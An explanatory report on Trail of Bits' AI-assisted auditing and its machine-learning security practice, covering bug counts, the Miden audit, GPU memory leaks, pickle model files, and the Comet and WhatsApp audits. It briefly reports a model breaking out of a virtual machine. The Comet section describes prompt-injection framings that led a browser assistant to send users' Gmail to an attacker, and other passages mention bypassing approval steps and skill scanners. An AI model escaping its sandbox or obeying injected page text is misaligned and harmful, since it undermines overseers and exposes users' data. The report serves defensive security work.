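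4. It held hackathons of two or three days, about every two months. In the first, staff cleared old issues from the firm's public code. In the second, engineers had to let Claude Code act without approving each step. People worked in pairs and reviewed each other's changes. Guido hoped that building things with AI would make it feel less like a threat to people's identity as experts.
5. It turned auditors' methods into "skills", which are reusable instructions for an agent, ideally with examples, limits and a way to check the output. A senior auditor wrote one for finding cryptographic code that leaks secrets through its running time. Guido said that auditors who do this make their expertise permanent and get credit for it, so they have less reason to fear replacement. By March 2026 the firm had 201 skills and 84 specialised agents.
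6. It gave people several kinds of sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can do little damage. It also set every developer's machine to refuse software packages less than seven days old. Fewer accidents meant fewer stories about AI doing something stupid.

In his conference talk, Guido said that he ran hackathons "instead of mandates" and forced nobody to adopt AI. That is hard to reconcile with how he treated people at level zero of the ladder, who refuse to use AI for security work. He told O'Reilly that their disagreement was about principles rather than skill, that he had "hard conversations" with them, and that some left. Staff could learn at their own pace, but refusing altogether had consequences. Because some of those who refused left, the firm's later results don't show how well the psychological remedies worked on them.

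It is also unclear whether a large library of skills makes agents better at finding bugs. Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, reports a warning from GitHub Security Lab, whose researchers check every AI report. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find logic bugs, which break a program's unwritten rules without necessarily making it crash. The simplest methods worked best. Toucan's ownership questions were meant to find bugs of this kind and needed elaborate prompts to work at all. Newer models may need less help, in which case some skills would be useful mainly for consistency or for obscure subjects.

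Trail of Bits should eventually be able to answer this for its own skills. O'Reilly reports that the company collects data on which skills people use and which break, and is building benchmarks that compare agents with conventional tools.

The firm waits a week before installing newly released packages because attackers often publish malicious ones and coding agents pull in packages from many sources. Guido pointed out that dozens of security companies scan new releases and usually spot a malicious one within hours, so the firm benefits from their work for free by waiting. He said the delay had protected the firm as much as its strict monitoring software had.

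The rule won't stop a backdoor that stays hidden for longer than a week, and a company that copies it needs exceptions for urgent security fixes. It also doesn't help if someone takes over the package repository and alters old packages. When a researcher at Trail of Bits tested 25 popular package managers against that attack, only two checked the integrity of everything they downloaded.

### What the bug counts show

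Guido reported that on certain engagements, where the code and the scope allowed it, the firm went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. An auditor ran many specialised agents over the codebase at once and then checked their findings. He also reported that, across the firm, AI in some form was the first to discover about 20% of the bugs reported to clients.

Together, these figures suggest that the 200-bug weeks are rare. Suppose an ordinary week of auditing produces 15 bugs, all found by people, and a week on a suitable engagement produces 15 found by people plus 185 found by AI. If only one week in fifty were suitable, the fifty weeks would yield 935 bugs, 20% of them found by AI. AI would have raised the firm's total by about a quarter, even though it raised the count in the suitable week about thirteenfold.

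This is only an illustration. Guido does not say whether the 200 bugs were counted before or after validation, and the 20% may cover months when the agents were less capable. If many of the 200 never reach a client's report, more than one week in fifty could be suitable. In any case, people were still the first to find about four-fifths of the bugs reported to clients.

Counting bugs also gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one. OpenZeppelin (2026), another auditing firm, reported 60 issues in a library for the Miden blockchain after about six weeks of work. None was critical or high severity, 11 were medium, 17 were low, and 32 were notes on matters such as a misleading name or a redundant instruction. One of the medium issues would have let someone without any key change a token's rules under one default configuration.

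Duplicates can also inflate a count. Two of OpenZeppelin's medium issues both describe procedures that return the wrong number of values, in different parts of the library. Another auditor might reasonably have reported them as one issue. An agent that finds a mistake in one place can easily search for every repetition of it. This helps the client but makes weekly totals hard to compare with those from before agents.

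The count leaves out the bugs that everyone missed, which should worry a client most. Researchers can estimate the misses by testing agents on code that people have already audited, but the human audits are imperfect too. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* describes such a test, built from smart contract auditing competitions. The test checks whether an agent finds the flaws that human auditors found. When an agent reports something else, OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether it is a false alarm or a flaw that the humans missed.

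The human findings can also be wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the benchmark's data and found at least four issues labelled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice, so an agent that rightly ignored them would have lost marks.

### The Miden audit

Dahlgren's account of the Miden audit, published in September 2026, gives a better idea of what AI can add to an audit than the weekly totals do. The Miden team approached Trail of Bits in late 2025, before its virtual machine was finished. The job included reviewing the core library, which contains cryptographic routines written in Miden's own assembly language. The auditors had never seen the language, and there were almost no tools for it. They had six months to prepare, so they used agents to build the tools.

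The language is hard to read because its instructions take their inputs from the top of a stack, a pile of values, and put their results back there. The code doesn't name the values, so a reader has to keep track of the pile. Dahlgren describes how the team dealt with this:

1. Within a few days, Claude built a prototype that let auditors navigate the code in an ordinary editor and see how each instruction changes the stack.
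2. Over several months, agents built a decompiler, which translates the assembly code into something more readable. Claude planned and wrote it, and Codex reviewed the code. Agents then compared its output with the original for a random selection of procedures, and each error became a permanent test.
3. The agents also built a static analysis engine.
4. Finally, they wrote a model of the virtual machine in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

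Some procedures can't be decompiled reliably. For instance, a loop may leave the stack at a different height each time it runs, so the same instruction reads from a different place. The team chose to translate a limited set of procedures correctly rather than guess at the rest.

The most serious flaw the tools found was a missing check on data supplied by the prover, the party that runs a program and produces the proof. OpenZeppelin explains that signatures, public keys and other outside data enter a Miden program through an unverified channel called the advice provider, so the program has to check them itself. One such input affecting Falcon signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers, went unchecked, so a dishonest prover could supply a value that made a forged signature pass.

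The tools were useful to the client too. In April 2026, before Dahlgren published his account, the Miden developer huitseeker (2026) proposed in *PoC* that the analysis engine run automatically on the core library. It had found problems he called "small but real", including a procedure that declared its inputs wrongly and several missing checks on the size of a number. A colleague worried that guessing the types of values would produce many false warnings. Huitseeker replied that the analysis didn't use the part of the decompiler that guesses types.

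Auditors can also find this sort of flaw without custom tools. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe a similar one in OpenVM, another virtual machine that produces proofs. Their firm's AI auditor found that a library accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, which let a dishonest prover fake a cryptographic test. They had scanned the code first with a simple prompt and then with skills written by experts. A person confirmed the flaw quickly because the AI had supplied a small working demonstration.

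OpenVM's library is written in Rust, though, which models know well. The case for building tools is stronger when the language is new. The Toucan team had suspected this, but they had imagined using a model in place of the missing tools. For Miden, models built conventional tools that auditors could test once and then reuse.

The Lean work produced the 95 machine-checked proofs, which show that procedures give the right answer for every input the specification allows, not just the inputs someone tested. The proofs cover a large component of the core library but not all of Miden, and they depend on the Lean model matching the real machine.

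Other teams have since done this on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved the main security properties of the messaging app Signal's library. The agents' proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The proofs mean what people think they mean only if those 26,000 lines are right, so human auditors could usefully spend their time checking them.

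### Limits and unsolved problems

Guido called prompt injection "an existential question for using AI on client code". An agent has to read the code it audits, and anyone who contributed to that code could have hidden an instruction in a comment, such as to send files to an outside server or skip a certain function. Even comments that weren't meant to mislead Codex confused it in 2023.

In March 2026, the firm's answer for sensitive clients was to cut the agent off from the web. This makes it much harder to steal the code but doesn't stop an instruction from steering the agent away from a flaw. Guido later said the firm was trying out a replacement for the agent's command line that restricts the agent's requests to the operating system. The firm also learned that sandboxes have limits when GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of a virtual machine.

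Confidentiality was simple during the Toucan pilot because the team sent OpenAI only public code. An AI-native firm can't limit itself to public code. Guido would like to run open models on the firm's own machines, which would keep client code in-house and might cost less, but in March 2026 he thought these models weren't good enough at coding. The firm was considering servers for models with more than 230 billion parameters. Speed was also a problem, because Guido had found that people won't use a slow model even if it is clever.

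Other firms may also struggle to match Trail of Bits's results, even though it has published most of its tools. Guido said the company is one of a few with access to restricted security models such as Claude Mythos, and that the AI labs are in effect "picking winners". He didn't say how much those models contributed to the 200-bug weeks.

Guido worries about how to charge for audits. Consultancies bill for time on the assumption that time roughly tracks expertise. If one auditor with agents can do many times the work of another, the client can no longer learn much from the hours billed. Guido thinks the value now lies in knowing where to point the agents and which of their findings are real.

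Guido expected the firm's pricing and its definition of an audit to change within six to twelve months of March 2026, but he had no replacement ready. Trail of Bits' catalogue lists a January 2026 audit for the blockchain company Offchain Labs as four weeks of work. Charging per bug would be worse, because an auditor would earn far more for reporting 32 notes than for finding one forged signature.

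## Testing the security of machine learning systems

Trail of Bits also reviews AI products, from the chips that run a model to the browser or messaging app that uses it. In March 2023 the firm opened a practice for this work under Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had led safety audits of software for drones and nuclear power plants. Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) explained that the firm opened the practice because people were rushing to adopt AI and the usual ways of measuring risk did not fit it well.

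### How the practice set about a review

Khlaaf took her method from industries where a software failure can kill people. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, started from the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. General-purpose models such as GPT-3 came with no such limits, so they had more possible uses, and more risks, than anyone could assess. Khlaaf therefore wanted a separate assessment for each use:

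1. The assessors write down what the system is for, who uses it or appears in its data, where trouble could enter, which groups it might treat unfairly and which assets need protection.
2. They work through combinations of these and list the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm.
3. They score each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable).
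4. They propose fixes, score the hazards again and repeat until the remaining risk is acceptable.

One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that detects skin cancer. If its training data contain too few images of darker skin, it may miss cancer in patients who aren't white. She scored this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. The score is less exact than it looks. She wrote that estimating how often an AI system will fail was an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

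Khlaaf also objected to treating alignment as a kind of safety. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt someone, so it needs a risk assessment whatever their intentions. (Guido had a different complaint to the CFTC, that users could get round a model's refusals.) She also distinguished safety work, which protects people from the system, from security work, which protects the system from attackers.

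After listing the hazards, the developer argues that the system is safe enough. The developer makes claims precise enough for someone to prove false and supports them with a safety case, which is documented evidence and reasoning. For example, "the program detects skin cancer accurately" is too vague to test. The developer might instead claim that the program misses no more than 5 in 100 melanomas on any skin tone, in photographs that clinic staff take with a particular camera. A good benchmark score would support that claim only if the benchmark resembled conditions in the clinic. The evidence covers how well the developer built the system and what an independent examiner found. US regulators already require safety cases from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body.

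### What the firm asked government to require

Khlaaf put this method to two US government bodies in 2023. The first was the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked for ideas on holding AI developers to account. Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, made four main requests:

- Auditors should test specific claims about a system instead of comparing it with accepted benchmarks.
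- They should be independent of the developer.
- Legislatures and regulators should help decide how much risk is acceptable. Otherwise AI companies would in effect decide it themselves.
- Safety-critical uses should need a regulator's approval of the safety case, while other uses should follow the existing rules of their industry.

She opposed a general licence for AI, arguing that AI systems had no software components that set them apart from other programs, so a licensing law would cover far too much ordinary software. That objection is fair if the law defines AI by its components, but weaker if the law defines it by what a model can do. A model that finds zero-days is useful to attackers in every industry, and a regulator of medical devices or cars is poorly placed to deal with it.

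The second submission to the government, sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), was *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*. Khlaaf wrote it with Michael Brown, who later led the Buttercup team. They addressed models that help attackers and asked for investment in systematic tests of models' hacking abilities, since most testing at the time consisted of people trying things by hand.

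Some of their technical advice is now out of date. They wrote that language models did no better than random guessing at finding vulnerabilities in code that wasn't public, and that apparent successes probably came from memorised examples. They preferred models that represent a program as a graph of connected parts. By 2026 the firm's own engineers were finding bugs with general language models every week. They also feared that specialised models would let unskilled people exploit known vulnerabilities before anyone had patched them, and that warning has held up better.

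In its March 2024 report, the NTIA recommended that the federal government work with others on guidelines for AI audits and auditors. Its head, Alan Davidson, went further and said the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). His position agrees with Khlaaf's on independence, but the NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, so nobody can attribute it to hers in particular. The report was advice to Congress and the executive branch and did not itself require audits.

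### The practice after Khlaaf

Khlaaf's team at Trail of Bits also did work for the British government. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, credits her with leading the cyber evaluations for the launch of the UK AI Safety Institute. She has since left the firm, and in December 2026 the AI Now Institute's *Related Press* described her as its chief AI scientist. Keith Hoodlet later held a broader post at Trail of Bits, as director of AI and application security, according to *Can Hackers Hijack Your Chatbot*, an episode of the podcast Your AI Injection.

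Trail of Bits still offers to analyse a system's operational design domain, but its 2026 sales page, *AI/ML Security and Safety*, gives more space to security testing and advertises "AI red teaming". Khlaaf criticised that term in 2023 because AI companies used it to mean looking for harmful outputs, whereas in security it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds.

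The page lists only two public AI reviews, both from 2023, which together took six person-weeks. This understates the practice's work, because Trail of Bits files its much larger WhatsApp audit under application security. The firm's public accounts of the WhatsApp and Comet audits describe flaws and fixes and don't mention a safety case, but both audits tested something the client needed to be true.

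### Hardware: LeftoverLocals

In January 2024 the practice disclosed a flaw in graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic for AI models. Tyler Sorensen, a member of Khlaaf's team and an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, discovered it. A GPU has small areas of fast "local memory" where a program keeps numbers it is about to reuse. On the vulnerable chips, this memory was not reliably cleared between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left there.

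Sorensen showed this with two short programs. One filled the local memory with a known number, such as 123, and the other read the memory without writing anything to it first. If the second program found 123, the chip leaked. The team tried 11 devices from seven manufacturers. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) gives the position at the time of disclosure:

| Manufacturer | Result | Fix by January 2024 |
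|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leaked | None yet; AMD was still considering its options |
| Apple | Leaked | In the A17 and M3 chips and some older devices, but not the M2 MacBook Air |
| Qualcomm | Leaked | New firmware for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak in the firm's test, but Google found one on other devices | New driver software in December 2023 |
| Nvidia and Arm | No leak | None needed, according to both companies |
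| Intel | No leak on two chips | No reply from Intel |

The team then used the flaw to eavesdrop on a chatbot, a model with 7 billion parameters that they ran on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports a leak of about 5.5 MB each time a program used the chip, adding up to about 181 MB for each query to the model. The first figure matches the chip's total local memory, which consists of 84 processing units with 64 KB each. The second is about 33 times larger because the model has roughly 33 layers, each of which passes through that memory in turn.

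About 80 MB of the leaked data consists of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is far less than the whole model, but it is enough to recognise a publicly available model, which the spy can then download. The spy next waits for the final layer. Its weights take up about 128 MB, but its input from the conversation takes up only about 4 KB and fits entirely in local memory. The spy can steal this input, repeat the last calculation using the downloaded weights, and recover the chatbot's answer.

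The copy was good but imperfect. Some words appeared twice or went missing, and once the spy got "Facebook" where the model had named something similar. The team also made the attack easier by replacing one part of the chatbot software with their own more conventional version, because the original didn't leave the full 4 KB in local memory. They said a more complicated attack would work without the change, but they did not demonstrate one.

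An attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU at the same time as the victim. Cloud companies seldom let customers share a GPU this way, and phones usually stop background apps from using the GPU. The flaw mattered most on shared servers and ordinary desktop computers, where the team observed it.

The proper fix is for the chip or its driver to wipe local memory as part of finishing each task. One set of drivers for AMD chips already wiped it, but as a separate task, so a spy's program could run first. Until a fix arrived, programmers could wipe the memory in their own code, but few could do this easily because GPU code is often deep inside libraries that other people wrote.

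Vulkan, a widely used standard for programming GPUs, already requires chips to respect the operating system's separation between programs. Sorensen's two programs tested whether chips met this requirement, and several manufacturers' chips failed. *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, last changed in June 2025, rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. It lists AMD's Instinct MI300X, which companies buy specifically for AI, among the vulnerable products.

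### Model files: pickle

Developers often distribute models as files that anyone can download, and for years many saved them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can make Python call almost any function. Opening a stranger's model may therefore run the stranger's code before the model is used.

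Earlier attacks used this to break into the organisation that loaded the file. In 2024 Trail of Bits described Sleepy Pickle, a technique in which the hidden code instead tampers with the model to target whoever relies on its answers. An organisation that checks its servers for intruders could miss this, because the damage is inside the model, which may seem to work normally. A variant lets an attacker keep a hold on a compromised system without being noticed.

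The firm's free tool Fickling takes a pickle file apart and shows what the file would do, without running it. It can also rewrite files, which lets testers make malicious samples to test their defences. Trail of Bits reports that it later added a scanner that accepts only contents on an approved list, or allowlist. This is stricter than searching for known dangerous functions, since an attacker can always look for one that nobody has listed, but it may block a harmless file that contains something unfamiliar.

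A better solution is a format that can't contain instructions. SafeTensors, which Trail of Bits reviewed in March 2023, stores the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Safer formats have not fully replaced pickle, though. In August 2025, the firm found that Meta was storing and loading models as pickle files throughout the servers for WhatsApp's new AI features. It rated the finding informational, its lowest rating.

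A safe file format doesn't protect against flaws in the software around a model, either. In 2023 the firm found 11 vulnerabilities in YOLOv7, a popular program for recognising objects in images. Some could let an attacker run code remotely, and others could make the same model behave differently in different settings. Later, a new employee doing a practice exercise in their first month found two memory flaws that could be reached remotely in Triton, Nvidia's software for serving models to users.

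### Applications: the Comet browser

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, before its launch. The assistant can read the page on screen, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Trail of Bits carried out the audit in April 2025 and published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026.

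The auditors first mapped how the assistant's tools could move data between the user's computer, with its cookies and logged-in accounts, and Perplexity's servers. An attacker who could control the assistant through text on a web page could also use those tools to send private data out.

The auditors found four ways of wording a prompt injection that the assistant would often obey. A page could present its instructions as:

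- directions for summarising the page
- a security check, such as a test for robots
- a message from the system that runs the assistant
- a request from the user.

They built five working exploits from these. In each, the user only asked the assistant to summarize a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant then collected the user's email from Gmail and sent it to the attacker.

One exploit worked only because the auditors had accidentally made spelling mistakes in a fake warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent. An assistant that resists one attack may fail to resist a slightly different version, so a failed attempt proves little about the product's safety.

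Trail of Bits recommended that developers keep outside content separate from genuine instructions, test repeatedly with new attacks and give an assistant only the permissions it needs. Limiting permissions is the most dependable of these because it reduces the damage even when an attack succeeds. It is also the hardest to apply in a browser, since people want the assistant to act in their accounts.

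Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company find and close the gaps before launch. A separate report on Simon Willison's weblog describes prompt injection in Comet, in which instructions in a Reddit post could lead the assistant to access the user's Gmail. According to that report, the flaw arose because the browser passed page text to the model without separating it from the user's request. This is the same underlying weakness that the audit dealt with, though the report doesn't prove that the earlier fixes failed.

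Other products have similar problems. Trail of Bits has exploited poor isolation in several AI browsers to leak data from one website to another, a kind of attack that developers of ordinary browsers spent years learning to prevent. It also bypassed the human approval step for commands on three agent platforms, so asking the user for permission is not a complete defense. The firm has also bypassed several scanners meant to catch malicious agent skills, including Cisco's.

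### Private inference: the WhatsApp audit

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. An AI model that summarises messages has to read them too, and the model is too demanding to run on most phones. Meta's Private Processing system sends the messages to a trusted execution environment, hardware meant to hide data even from the owner of the server. The phone first asks for an attestation, a signed report that includes a fingerprint of the software inside. If the fingerprint matches that of the approved software, the phone sends the messages.

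Meta's claim was that not even Meta could read them. It was the sort of claim Khlaaf had wanted, because an auditor could try to prove it false. The audit, dated August 2025, took 12 weeks of work and found 28 issues, according to Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Eight were of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the serious ones:

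| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint | Use a setting to load hostile code that copies messages | Strict checks on what settings may contain |
| The fingerprint left out the tables that describe the computer's hardware | Invent a fake device with access to protected memory | Start-up software that verifies the tables, so that tampering changes the fingerprint |
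| WhatsApp trusted the processor firmware's own report of its patch level | Run old firmware with known vulnerabilities and pass it off as new | A check against a certificate signed by AMD, which makes the processor |
| The attestation contained nothing to show when the server had made it | Steal one attestation and reuse it indefinitely on a fake server | A random value that ties each attestation to a single connection |

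The missing date was especially dangerous because somebody who broke into a protected server once could have kept running an imitation of it anywhere in the world, and phones would have sent it their owners' messages. The problems with settings and hardware tables came from a simpler mistake, a fingerprint that was accurate but didn't cover everything that could change how the system behaved.

Another high-severity finding was that the system did not check the attestation of its Nvidia GPUs. Without that check, the protected processor could send messages to an unverified GPU, which would limit the value of protecting the processor.

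Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues and partly addressed four. It chose to leave the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons in the report. Trail of Bits concluded that the hardware approach can work and that the flaws were in Meta's implementation. Testing the system with deliberately bad inputs would have caught many of them. The firm also warned that the AMD technology doesn't fully protect against an attacker who can physically tamper with the machine, so Meta had to add controls over which processors a phone will trust.

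Outsiders still have difficulty checking the claim, because they need to rebuild the server software from its source and confirm that it produces the same fingerprint. The firm rated their inability to do this a high-severity issue. In April 2026 it wrote that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility "remains challenging". The system has also changed since the audit, and Meta published new versions of its technical guide, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in March and October 2026.
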